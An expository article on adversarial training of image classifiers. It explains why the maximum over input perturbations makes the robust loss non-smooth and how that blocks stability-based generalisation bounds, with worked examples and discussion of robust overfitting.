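# Why the non-smoothness of the adversarial loss makes generalisation harder to analyse than in standard supervised learning

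## Adversarial training and the generalisation gap

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not alter the model's answer. Someone who knows an ordinary classifier can make it name the wrong object by shifting a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. Adversarial training generates such examples throughout training and fits the model to them instead of the originals. The resulting resistance carries over to new photographs much less well than ordinary accuracy does. One obstacle to bounding this shortfall is that the adversarial loss is the maximum of the ordinary loss over the allowed changes to an input, and a maximum can have corners even when the ordinary loss has none.

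### The standard loss and the adversarial loss

A training set holds $n$ examples $z = (x, y)$, each an input $x$, such as an image, with its correct label $y$. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers in the model that training adjusts. The standard loss $g(\theta; z)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on $z$. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. Standard training lowers the average of $g$ over the training set by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each of $T$ steps, the algorithm draws one example or a small batch and computes the gradient of $g$ with respect to $\theta$, which points in the direction of steepest increase. It then subtracts the gradient times the step size $\alpha$ from $\theta$.

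Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work uses. In place of $g$ they minimise the adversarial loss, which many papers call the robust loss:

$$h(\theta; z) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} g(\theta; (x', y)).$$

The perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make to the input, as measured by the norm $\|\cdot\|$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the most common choice, the size of a change is the largest change in any single coordinate. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of $8/255$ lets the attacker move every colour value in the image by up to 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The attacker may also leave the input unchanged, so $h$ is never smaller than $g$. No permitted change to that input can push the loss above $h$, so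 a low value of $h$ guarantees that the loss stays low.

Finding the worst permitted input, with $\theta$ held fixed, is the inner maximisation. For a neural network the loss as a function of the input has many local peaks, and training has to make do with an approximate search. The usual one is the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. It begins at a random point $x_0$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and repeats

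$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + s \cdot \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x g(\theta; (x_k, y))\big)$$

for a fixed number of steps $K$. Here $s$ is the attack's own step size, separate from $\alpha$. The sign function keeps only the direction of each coordinate of the gradient, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount $s$. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original to the edge of the permitted range. After the last attack step the algorithm updates the parameters as in standard training, but at the altered input:

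$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\, \nabla_\theta g(\theta_t; (x_K, y)).$$

The gradient in this update takes $x_K$ as a constant, although a different $\theta_t$ would have led the attack to a different input.

PGD can only underestimate $h$. To see by how much, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The final loss values for each image were close together, with no outliers, even though the end points were typically far apart. This is good evidence that PGD comes near the maximum, though they acknowledge that every run could have missed an isolated higher peak.

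### The generalisation gap

A model that does well on its training examples may have memorised their peculiarities. The generalisation gap measures how much worse it does on new data from the same source:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,[g(\theta; z)] \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(\theta; z_i),$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the parameters at the end of training and $\mathbb{E}_z$ for the average over all the examples that the source could produce. The robust generalisation gap is the same difference with $h$ in place of $g$. Theorists mostly bound its expected value, averaging over the draw of the training set and the random choices of the algorithm.

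Each generalisation gap is a difference between two terms, and replacing $g$ with $h$ raises both, so $h \ge g$ does not determine which gap is larger. Showing that adversarial training generalises worse requires experiments or a separate proof.

### Lipschitz, smooth and convex functions

Proofs about the generalisation gap rely on a few properties of the loss as a function of $\theta$. The one-variable functions $\theta^2$ and $|\theta|$ are enough to illustrate them.

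A function $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz if it changes by at most $L$ times the change in its argument, $|f(u) - f(v)| \le L|u - v|$. The absolute value is 1-Lipschitz because its slope is never steeper than 1. The parabola gets steeper without limit as $\theta$ grows, so no single $L$ works on the whole line. On the interval from $-1$ to $1$, however, it is 2-Lipschitz.

Smoothness places the same kind of limit on the gradient. A function is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the change in the argument. The parabola $\theta^2$ has gradient $2\theta$, so it is 2-smooth. The absolute value has slope $-1$ to the left of zero and $+1$ to the right. Between $-t$ and $t$ the slope changes by 2 over a distance of $2t$, so $\beta$ would have to be at least $1/t$. This grows without bound as $t$ shrinks to zero, so the absolute value is not $\beta$-smooth for any $\beta$. A point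 where the gradient jumps, such as zero for the absolute value, is called a kink.

A convex function may or may not have kinks. A differentiable function is convex if it lies on or above each of its tangent lines, so that $f(u) \ge f(v) + f'(v)(u - v)$ for all $u$ and $v$. The parabola $f(u) = u^2$ is convex because $u^2 - v^2 - 2v(u - v) = (u - v)^2 \ge 0$. The absolute value is also convex, but it has no tangent at zero, so the definition needs a substitute for the slope there. A subgradient of $f$ at $v$ is any number $a$ such that $f(u) \ge f(v) + a(u - v)$ for all $u$. The parabola's only subgradient at each point is its ordinary slope. At zero, every number from $-1$ to $1$ is a subgradient of the absolute value, and an algorithm that lands there has to use one of them. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in $\theta$, so mathematicians use local versions of the subgradient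 definition, which also allow several slopes at a kink.

The absolute value $|\theta|$ is the maximum of the two lines $\theta$ and $-\theta$. Each line is smooth, but their maximum has a kink where they cross. The adversarial loss is a maximum over a ball of inputs, so it can have kinks for the same reason.

### Robust overfitting

In standard deep learning, practitioners often train for as long as they can, because error on new data tends to keep falling or level off. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that adversarial training behaves differently. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a Wide ResNet, a common image network, of depth 28 and width factor 10. The attack was PGD with ten steps of size $2/255$ and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $8/255$. The step size for the parameters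 started at 0.1, and they divided it by ten after 100 epochs (passes through the data) and again after 150.

They tracked robust test error, the percentage of test images that the network misclassifies under the attack. It reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut in the step size. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while the robust loss on the training set kept falling. Rice and colleagues named this pattern robust overfitting. Error on unaltered test images, however, was slightly lower at the end (13.4%) than when robust error was lowest (13.9%). The same comparison on their other datasets, again under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, gave the following results.

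| Dataset | Radius | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end | Standard test error, same two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2%, 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9%, 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3%, 45.9% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0%, 50.5% |

The ImageNet row is the least certain because Rice and colleagues continued training an existing model, and its error varied widely from epoch to epoch.

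The training and test attacks were the same, so the rise in robust test error does not come from a stronger attack at test time. Doubling the network's width lowered robust test error on CIFAR-10 throughout training, but it still rose from 41.8% at its best to 48.8% at the end. Cutting the step size more gradually gave smoother curves with the same rise. The simplest remedy was to stop training early. On a smaller network, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and chose the stopping point by the robust error on those. This gave a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% at the best stopping point identified in hindsight. Penalties on large parameters and standard ways of varying the training images did no better than early stopping when used alone.

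These figures come from the networks and attacks of 2020, but later work found the same pattern. In *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, Tian and Mao (2025) trained on CIFAR-10 with a cruder attack of three steps of size $7/255$, at the same radius of $8/255$. Test error under that attack again began to rise after the training step size was cut at epoch 100.

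### A blocked proof and a cause

In standard training, a well-known result gives reason to expect a small gap. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved that SGD generalises if it does not run for too many steps and the loss is Lipschitz and smooth in the parameters. They used uniform stability, a bound on how much the loss on any example changes when one training example is replaced. Stability limits the gap for any loss, including the adversarial loss $h$, but their proof that SGD is stable uses smoothness, and $h is generally not smooth. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, describe this as a major challenge for the theory because the standard technique does not apply to the adversarial loss.

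The contrast with standard training is less clear in practice than in theory. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, and so has a kink at zero. The standard loss $g$ of such a network therefore has kinks too. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this but still assume that $g$ is smooth, citing work showing that the loss of very large networks is nearly smooth in a weaker sense. The assumption is useful even where it is false, because under it any kink in $h$ must come from the maximum.

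This analysis does not show that the kinks in $h$ cause robust overfitting. The theorem of Hardt and colleagues gives a sufficient condition for a small gap, and it implies nothing about the gap when that condition fails. Suppose the task is to guess a random number $z$ and the loss is $|\theta - z|$. The sample median minimises the average loss on a sample. This loss has a kink for every data point, yet its average on a large sample is close to its expected value on new numbers. Smoothness alone does not guarantee a small gap either. Fitting a polynomial with $n$ coefficients to $n$ noisy measurements by least squares minimises a smooth, convex loss, but the curve can go through every measurement and still predict new ones badly.

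The experiments do not clearly show that kinks in the adversarial loss cause the late rise in robust test error. The loss can have kinks from the first epoch, but on CIFAR-10 robust test error fell for about a hundred epochs before it began to rise, and an explanation based on kinks alone would have to account for that delay. ReLU networks under standard training also have kinks in their loss, yet their test error does not usually show a comparable late rise. The kinks added by the maximum over perturbations may be more frequent or more severe than those from ReLU, but this needs to be measured.

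Xiao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the robust gap with an extra term that grows with $\varepsilon$ and the number of steps, and they offer it as an understanding of robust overfitting. But an upper bound can grow without the gap itself growing. Their lower bound is stronger evidence, but it applies to the distance between the parameters learned from two nearly identical training sets, and parameters can differ a good deal while the losses stay close. Tian and Mao are more careful. They concede that upper bounds may be inadequate to explain poor generalisation, though they believe their experiments support the explanation they draw from their own bounds.

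At least one rival account of robust overfitting does not rely on non-smoothness. In *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, Xu and Zhang (2024) look at the curvature of the adversarial loss and the noise that SGD introduces by using a few examples at a time. On their account, the cut in step size first narrows the random spread of the parameters along the steepest directions, and robust test error drops. The curvature then keeps increasing during training until it outweighs the narrower spread, and the error rises again. Their epoch-by-epoch estimates of both quantities give the account some support, but the theory behind it is again an upper bound. In the version published in August 2026, Xu and Zhang still describe earlier work as failing to give a satisfactory mechanistic interpretation of robust overfitting.

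Their method also cannot rule out kinks. It relies on the adversarial loss having second derivatives almost everywhere, which they argue holds for networks made of smooth pieces. The absolute value function also meets that condition, even though it has a kink at zero. Its second derivative is zero everywhere else, so measuring curvature at any other point would miss the kink.

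## How smoothness bounds the gap in standard training

Hardt and colleagues bound the generalisation gap by limiting how much the trained model depends on any single example. If swapping one of 50,000 photographs for another barely changes the model, it cannot have relied much on memorising that photograph, so its loss on that photograph should be close to its loss on a new one. The bound requires a definition of stability, a short argument that stability limits the gap, and a proof that SGD is stable.

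### Uniform stability and parameter stability

The definition goes back to Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*. Let $S$ be a training set, $S'$ another that differs from it in one example, and $\theta_S$ the parameters that an algorithm learns from $S$. The algorithm is $\gamma$-uniformly stable if

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,g(\theta_S; z) - g(\theta_{S'}; z)\,] \le \gamma$$

for every example $z$ and every such pair of training sets. The expectation averages over the algorithm's own random choices, such as which examples SGD draws. Bousquet and Elisseeff considered algorithms without randomness and removed an example instead of replacing it. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most twice as much.

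At one extreme, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same parameters has $\gamma = 0$ and an expected gap of zero. At the other, an algorithm that stores its training examples in a lookup table might have loss 0 on those examples and loss 1 on everything else. Replacing one of them raises the loss on the removed example from 0 to 1, so $\gamma = 1$, and the gap is also 1 if new examples almost never repeat old ones.

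The proof that $\gamma$ bounds the expected gap is short. Draw one extra example $z'$ from the source, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the training set with $z'$ in place of $z_i$. The expected loss on new data is $\mathbb{E}\,g(\theta_S; z')$, and the expected loss on the $i$-th training example is $\mathbb{E}\,g(\theta_S; z_i)$. Since $z_i$ and $z'$ are independent draws from the same source, exchanging their names leaves every expectation unchanged, and so $\mathbb{E}\,g(\theta_S; z_i) = \mathbb{E}\,g(\theta_{S^{(i)}}; z')$. Averaging over $i$ gives

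$$\text{expected gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,[\,g(\theta_S; z') - g(\theta_{S^{(i)}}; z')\,] \le \gamma.$$

Each term compares two models on the same example $z'$. The models' training sets differ in only one example, so no term exceeds $\gamma$. Swapping the two training sets shows that the gap is also at least $-\gamma$. This argument does not depend on the shape of the loss, so it also applies to $h$. It involves only the parameters that the algorithm reaches, whereas uniform convergence bounds the gap simultaneously for all possible parameters.

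Losses are awkward to follow through thousands of training steps, so the usual proof follows the parameters instead. Parameter stability is the largest expected distance $\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_S - \theta_{S'}\|$ over all pairs of training sets that differ in one example. The literature calls it uniform argument stability. If the loss is $L$-Lipschitz, two models at distance $\delta$ have losses at most $L\delta$ apart on every example. Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, write out the whole chain:

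$$\text{expected gap} \;\le\; \text{uniform stability} \;\le\; L \times \text{parameter stability}.$$

The distance between two random runs depends on how one pairs them. Theorists have both runs draw the same position in the training set at each step, so the runs use different examples only when they draw the replaced one. This pairing is valid because uniform stability depends only on each run's expected loss, which the pairing does not change.

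### The proof for convex losses

Suppose that $g$ is convex, $L$-Lipschitz and $\beta$-smooth in $\theta$ for every example, and that the step size $\alpha$ is at most $2/\beta$. Suppose also that SGD starts from the same parameters on $S$ and on $S'$. Let $\delta_t = \|\theta_t - \theta'_t\|$ be the distance between the two runs' parameters after $t$ steps, so $\delta_0 = 0$.

With probability $1/n$, a step samples the example that differs between the two training sets. The two runs then follow different gradients, which may point in opposite directions. Each gradient has length at most $L$, so each run moves by at most $\alpha L$ and the distance between them grows by at most $2\alpha L$.

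With probability $1 - 1/n$, both runs draw the same example $z$. They may still drift apart, because they evaluate its gradient at different parameters. Let $d = \nabla_\theta g(\theta_t; z) - \nabla_\theta g(\theta'_t; z)$ be the difference between the two gradients. Expanding the square gives

$$\delta_{t+1}^2 = \delta_t^2 - 2\alpha\,\langle d,\, \theta_t - \theta'_t\rangle + \alpha^2\|d\|^2.$$

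For a convex loss the inner product is never negative, so the middle term pulls the runs together. The last term pushes them apart, since a step can overshoot. The proof works only if the pull is at least as large as the overshoot, and here it relies on smoothness, through the inequality

$$\langle d,\, \theta_t - \theta'_t\rangle \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\|d\|^2.$$

This property is the co-coercivity of the gradient. It means that the more the two gradients differ, the more strongly they pull the runs together. Substituting it gives

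$$\delta_{t+1}^2 \le \delta_t^2 - \alpha\left(\frac{2}{\beta} - \alpha\right)\|d\|^2 \le \delta_t^2,$$

where the bracket is not negative because $\alpha \le 2/\beta$. Mathematicians call an update non-expansive if, like this one, it never increases the distance between two points.

For the parabola $\beta\theta^2/2$, a gradient step multiplies the distance between any two points by $|1 - \alpha\beta|$, which is at most 1 exactly when $\alpha \le 2/\beta$. The absolute value $|\theta|$ lacks this property because of its kink at zero. If one run is at $0.001$ and the other at $-0.001$, a gradient step of size $0.01$ moves them to $-0.009$ and $0.009$, and the distance between them grows from $0.002$ to $0.018$. The gradients pull the runs together, but each run overshoots because the step is ten times its distance from the kink.

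Without smoothness, no argument can show that this step is non-expansive. For differentiable convex functions, the Baillon-Haddad theorem, which *An enhanced Baillon-Haddad theorem for convex functions on convex sets* (2019) extends, makes $\beta$-smoothness equivalent to co-coercivity of the gradient with constant $1/\beta$. According to *A simple proof of the Baillon-Haddad theorem on open subsets of Hilbert spaces* (2022), co-coercivity is equivalent to the non-expansiveness of a map that is, up to sign, the gradient step with $\alpha = 2/\beta$. So if a differentiable convex loss is not $\beta$-smooth, a step of size $2/\beta$ moves some pair of points further apart. If the loss is not smooth for any $\beta$, this happens at every step size. A proof for a non-smooth loss therefore has to allow some growth on shared examples and limit it in another way.

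For a smooth convex loss there is no such growth, and the two cases combine into

$$\mathbb{E}\,\delta_{t+1} \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\mathbb{E}\,\delta_t + \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbb{E}\,\delta_t + 2\alpha L\right) = \mathbb{E}\,\delta_t + \frac{2\alpha L}{n}.$$

After $T$ steps the expected distance is at most $2L\alpha T/n$. If the step size changes during training, with $\alpha_t$ at step $t$, the sum of the step sizes replaces $\alpha T$. Multiplying by $L$ once more gives the theorem of Hardt and colleagues:

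$$\text{expected gap} \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t.$$

For example, suppose there are $n = 50{,}000$ training examples and $T = 10{,}000$ steps, with $\alpha = 0.01$, $L = 1$ and $\beta = 1$. SGD draws the replaced example 0.2 times on average, and each draw adds at most $0.02$ to the distance between the two models' parameters. The expected distance is therefore at most $2L\alpha T/n = 0.004$, and because $L = 1$, the expected gap is also at most $0.004$. In about 82% of runs, SGD never draws the replaced example and the two models are identical. Without the non-expansive step, the Lipschitz property would only bound the distance by $2\alpha L T = 200$.

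*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) derives the same bound by counting steps. Replacing example $i$ changes the loss by at most $2L^2$ times the sum of the step sizes at the steps that draw $i$. Averaging over all $n$ examples counts every step once, so the average change is at most $(2L^2/n)\sum_t \alpha_t$ for any fixed training set and sequence of draws, however unevenly SGD spreads its steps over the examples.

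The bound grows with every step, and for general convex losses this growth is unavoidable. In *Stability of SGD*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) constructed a smooth convex loss and a pair of training sets for which uniform stability grows in proportion to the sum of the step sizes divided by $n$. In the reference setting their lower bound is $0.001$, a quarter of the upper bound. They also remark that generalisation in practice does not commonly deteriorate as training goes on. Since the bound for smooth losses also grows with $T$, such growth cannot by itself explain why adversarial training overfits late and standard training usually does not.

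Strong convexity stops the bound from growing with the number of steps. A loss is $\mu$-strongly convex if it remains convex after subtracting $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. When $\alpha \le 1/\beta$, a step on a shared example then multiplies the distance by at most $1 - \alpha\mu$, so the effect of earlier differences fades. Hardt and colleagues obtain the bound $2L^2/(\mu n)$ for any number of steps. They confine the parameters to a bounded region because the gradients of a strongly convex function would otherwise be unbounded. With $\mu = 0.1$ and the other reference values, the bound is $0.0004$. Averaging the parameters over the whole run also helps, but only by a factor of about two.

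Many practitioners add momentum to SGD. The algorithm keeps a running total $m_t = \rho\, m_{t-1} + \nabla_\theta g(\theta_t; z)$ of past gradients, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and moves the parameters by $-\alpha m_t$. Hardt and colleagues suspected that momentum might speed up training but worsen generalisation. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026), Lei, Wang and Yuan show that this harm is limited for smooth convex losses. Momentum increases their bound on the typical parameter distance by a factor of order $1/(1-\rho)^{3/2}$, which is about 32 for the common choice $\rho = 0.9$. They replace the Lipschitz assumption with a property of smooth, non-negative losses, $\|\nabla g\|^2 \le 2\beta g$, which ensures that the gradient is small when the loss is low. Their proof therefore uses smoothness twice, for this inequality and for co-coercivity.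 It also requires smaller steps, of at most about $0.0025/\beta$ at $\rho = 0.9$, which is a quarter of the step size in the reference setting.

Lei and colleagues measure stability as an average over random training sets, whereas uniform stability is measured on the worst pair of training sets. The difference matters because a smooth convex loss does not make every gradient-based algorithm uniformly stable. Attia and Koren constructed a smooth, convex and Lipschitz loss on which a version of Nesterov's momentum method has a uniform stability that grows exponentially with the number of steps. That version computes the gradient over the entire training set at each step and increases the momentum over time.

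### Losses that are not convex

Without convexity, as with most neural networks, the inner product in the proof can be negative and the gradients can push the runs apart. Smoothness still limits how fast this happens. The two gradients differ by at most $\beta\delta_t$, and by the triangle inequality a step on a shared example gives

$$\delta_{t+1} \le \delta_t + \alpha\beta\,\delta_t = (1 + \alpha\beta)\,\delta_t.$$

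On the upside-down parabola $-\beta\theta^2/2$ this holds with equality, since two points on either side of the peak slide down opposite slopes.

A factor slightly above 1 matters a great deal over many steps. With a constant step size, the bound on the expected distance becomes roughly

$$\frac{2L}{\beta n}\left((1 + \alpha\beta)^T - 1\right).$$

In the reference setting, $(1.01)^{10{,}000}$ is about $10^{43}$, and the bound exceeds $10^{38}$, although the two runs cannot end more than 200 apart. Zhang and colleagues constructed smooth non-convex losses for which the distance between the two runs does grow exponentially in $T$ under a constant step size. Any useful bound for a constant step size therefore needs further assumptions about the loss or the data.

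Hardt and colleagues avoid this by shrinking the steps. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) explains why the steps must shrink as fast as $1/t$. Over a whole run, the factors $1 + \alpha_t\beta$ multiply to about $\exp(\beta\sum_t \alpha_t)$. This product grows only as a power of $T$ if the sum of the step sizes grows no faster than $\log T$, which requires steps of order $1/t$. With $\alpha_t = c/t$ for a constant $c$, the product is about $T^{\beta c}$.

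That is still too large to be useful when $\beta c$ is 1 or more, and the proof needs a further idea. The two runs are identical until SGD first draws the replaced example, and the probability that this happens within the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$. By the time the runs separate, the steps have usually become small. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1. If the replaced example turns up within the first $t_0$ steps, the losses differ by at most 1. If it does not, the growth starts only at $t_0$. Together these give

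$$\gamma \le \frac{t_0}{n} + \frac{2L^2\,(T/t_0)^{q}}{\beta(n-1)}, \qquad \text{where } q = \beta c.$$

A later $t_0$ makes an early draw more likely but leaves less time for the runs to diverge. Choosing $t_0$ to balance the two terms gives

$$\gamma \le \frac{q+1}{q\,(n-1)}\,\big(2cL^2\,T^{q}\big)^{1/(q+1)}.$$

The bound grows as $T^{q/(q+1)}$, where the exponent is always below 1. The exponent is $\tfrac12$ when $q = 1$ and $0.9$ when $q = 9$, so a more sharply curved loss or larger steps bring it closer to 1. With $c = 1$ and the reference values of $n$, $T$, $L$ and $\beta$, the best $t_0$ is about 141 and the bound is about $0.0057$, close to the convex figure. However, the step sizes add up to about 10, compared with 100 for the constant steps. Zhang and colleagues later improved the bound to order $(T/n)^{\beta c}/n$ for small $\beta c$ and a wide range of $T$ above $n$, and proved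 a matching lower bound.

Steps of order $1/t$ are uncommon in practice because they slow training. When Ma and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10, steps of order $1/\sqrt{t}$ reduced the error faster and reached higher test accuracy than steps of order $1/t$. Rice and colleagues kept the step size at 0.1 for the first hundred epochs of adversarial training. The non-convex theorem would not cover this schedule even if the adversarial loss were smooth.

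Ma and colleagues allow larger steps for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive $a$ multiplies the output by $a^H$ for a fixed $H$. Many ReLU networks without bias terms have this property. Rescaling the parameters does not change which class such a network predicts, so only their direction matters. For $H = 3$, a step of size $\alpha$ moves the direction as much as a step of size $\alpha\|\theta\|$ would on parameters of length 1. If the parameters shrink during training, steps of order $1/\sqrt{t}$ can therefore act on the direction like steps of order $1/t$, and the earlier argument applies to the directions. The result requires noisy labels. It also requires the training loss, measured at parameters of length 1, to stay at or above half of the lowest expected loss on new data. A network that fits its noisy labels almost perfectly may violate this second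 condition.

### Stability is sufficient but not necessary

Small parameter distances guarantee stable losses, and stable losses guarantee a small expected gap, but neither converse holds. For example, swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their connections, can move the parameters a long way without changing any output. A large upper bound on stability is weaker evidence of a large gap than actual instability would be, because the algorithm may still be stable.

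Hardt and colleagues tested how loose their bounds were in practice. They trained pairs of networks from the same random seed on datasets that differed in one example, and measured the distance between the parameters every 100 steps. The distance grew sublinearly with the number of steps, even where the theory allowed exponential growth. It tended to rise and fall with the generalisation gap, and halving the step size roughly halved the gap. On ImageNet, the distance grew considerably faster when the replaced example came at the start of each epoch than when it came at the end. These results support parameter distance as a useful measure for standard training, but they do not show that the upper bound predicts the actual gap.

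The expected gap is also an average over training sets, so the gap on a particular set can be larger. For losses between 0 and $M$, earlier work had shown that the gap of a $\gamma$-uniformly stable algorithm is, with high probability, at most of order $\gamma + M/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that some stable algorithms have a gap this large. Other stable algorithms have smaller gaps. With $M = 1$ and $n = 50{,}000$, the term $M/\sqrt{n}$ is about $0.0045$, slightly more than the $0.004$ that stability contributes in the reference setting.

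An example from Shin and Park shows how much uniform stability and the gap can differ. Each example $z$ is 0 or 1, and the loss is $-Lz\theta$, which is linear in the single parameter $\theta$ and therefore convex and smooth. Gradient descent on the whole training set raises $\theta$ at every step by $\alpha L$ times the fraction of ones. A computer with limited precision rounds this increase to the nearest multiple of some $\Delta$. If the increase is just below the point where it would round up, changing a single 0 to a 1 can make it round to the next multiple, so a run on the changed training set moves $\Delta$ further at every step. After $T$ steps the two runs are $\Delta T$ apart, however large the training set. Uniform stability is then at least of order $L\Delta T$, which gives no useful bound on the gap.

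Most training sets are not that close to a switching point. Shin and Park prove that the expected gap for such zero-or-one data is at most $2\alpha L^2 T/\sqrt{n}$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows if $\alpha$ and $T$ stay fixed. Rounding makes the update jump at a threshold, much as a kink makes the gradient jump. In this case the jump breaks uniform stability but does not keep the gap large.

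## Why the maximum makes the loss non-smooth

When two runs of standard SGD draw the same example, they compute the loss gradient at the same input but at slightly different parameters. In adversarial training the inputs also differ, because each run uses the worst permitted input for its own parameters $\theta$. These inputs can lie at opposite ends of the permitted range even when the parameters are almost equal, so the gradients can differ by a fixed amount no matter how close the parameters are.

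### Danskin's theorem

Differentiating $h$ looks awkward, since a change in $\theta$ also changes the worst input. A theorem that the mathematician John Danskin published in the 1960s shows that, to first order, one can ignore the movement of the input. Let $X^*(\theta)$ be the set of permitted inputs at which $g$ is largest. Suppose that $g$ is differentiable in $\theta$ and that $\nabla_\theta g$ varies continuously with both the parameters and the input. Then the directional derivative of $h$, its rate of change as $\theta$ moves in the direction $v$, is

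$$h'(\theta; v) = \max_{x' \in X^*(\theta)} \langle v,\, \nabla_\theta g(\theta; (x', y))\rangle.$$

The proof compares $h$ with $g$ at a fixed input. Suppose the parameters move from $\theta$ to $\theta + tv$ for a small $t > 0$, and let $x^*$ be any worst input at $\theta$. With the input fixed at $x^*$, $g$ equals $h$ at $\theta$ and is no larger than $h$ at $\theta + tv$, so $h$ rises by at least as much as $g$ does. Now let $x_t$ be a worst input at $\theta + tv$. With the input fixed at $x_t$, $g$ equals $h$ at $\theta + tv$ and is no larger than $h$ at $\theta$, so $h$ rises by no more than $g$ does. As $t$ shrinks to zero, the inputs $x_t$ can only approach members of $X^*(\theta)$, and the continuity of the gradient makes the lower and upper limits agree.

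If there is a single worst input $x^*$, the formula is linear in $v$, and $h$ has the gradient $\nabla_\theta g(\theta; (x^*, y))$. Mądry and colleagues use this fact to justify the update in adversarial training, which treats the attacked input as a constant. If several worst inputs have different parameter gradients, the slopes along $v$ and $-v$ do not sum to zero for some $v$, so $h$ has a kink at $\theta$. Several worst inputs with the same parameter gradient do not cause a kink.

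The theorem describes $h$ at one value of $\theta$ at a time, whereas $\beta$-smoothness compares the gradients at two values. A unique worst input at each of the two values does not make those gradients close, because the worst input may have jumped in between. Even when it moves continuously, it may move too fast. Take $g = \theta x' - x'^4/4$ with $x'$ and $\theta$ both between $-1$ and $1$. For each $\theta$ the only maximiser is the cube root of $\theta$, and so

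$$h(\theta) = \tfrac{3}{4}|\theta|^{4/3}, \qquad h'(\theta) = \theta^{1/3}.$$

This $h$ has a gradient everywhere and no kink, but its gradient changes by $0.2$ between $-0.001$ and $0.001$. That change is 100 times the distance between the two points, and the ratio grows without limit closer to zero. This happens even though the inner function is linear in $\theta$, and so as smooth as a function can be. Both kinds of failure disappear if $g$ is strongly concave in the input, meaning that it curves downwards at no less than a fixed rate. *On the Convergence of Proximal Algorithms for Weakly-convex Min-max Optimization* (2026) proves this in a more general setting. However, Xiao and colleagues point out that the losses of real networks are not strongly concave in the input.

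### A one-parameter example

A classifier with one parameter and one input is enough to show the problem. It gives the label $y = 1$ a score of $\theta x$, and its loss is the logistic loss $g(\theta; (x, y)) = \log(1 + \exp(-y\theta x))$. For the example $x = 1$, $y = 1$ and the radius $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker may choose any $x'$ from $0.9$ to $1.1$.

The loss is largest when the score $\theta x'$ is smallest. For positive $\theta$ the attacker therefore picks $x' = 0.9$, and for negative $\theta$ picks $x' = 1.1$. Both cases fit into one formula:

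$$h(\theta) = \log\big(1 + \exp(-\theta + 0.1|\theta|)\big).$$

At $\theta = 0$ the score is zero for every input, so every permitted $x'$ is a maximiser. The slope of $g$ there is $-x'/2$, which ranges from $-0.55$ to $-0.45$ over the permitted inputs. By Danskin's formula, the derivative of $h$ in each direction is the largest of the derivatives of $g$ in that direction, so the slope of $h$ is $-0.55$ just to the left of zero and $-0.45$ just to the right. For any fixed permitted $x'$, $g$ is smooth with $\beta$ of about $0.3$, so the jump of $0.1$ comes entirely from the maximiser switching from $1.1$ to $0.9$ as $\theta$ increases through zero.

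Suppose two runs start at $-\delta$ and $+\delta$, with $\delta$ tiny, and both take a gradient step of size $\alpha$ on this example. To leading order, the left run moves to $-\delta + 0.55\alpha$ and the right run to $\delta + 0.45\alpha$. The left run overtakes the right one, and they end up $0.1\alpha - 2\delta$ apart, which exceeds the original distance of $2\delta$ whenever $\delta < 0.025\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, the distance grows from $0.0002$ to $0.0008$. The same step on the unperturbed example would have shrunk the distance to about $0.0001995$.

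The convex proof for standard training requires such a step to be non-expansive. A step on $g$ at any fixed permitted input meets this requirement for every step size up to about 6.6. A step on $h$ fails it at every step size, because for any positive $\alpha$ there are values of $\delta$ below $0.025\alpha$.

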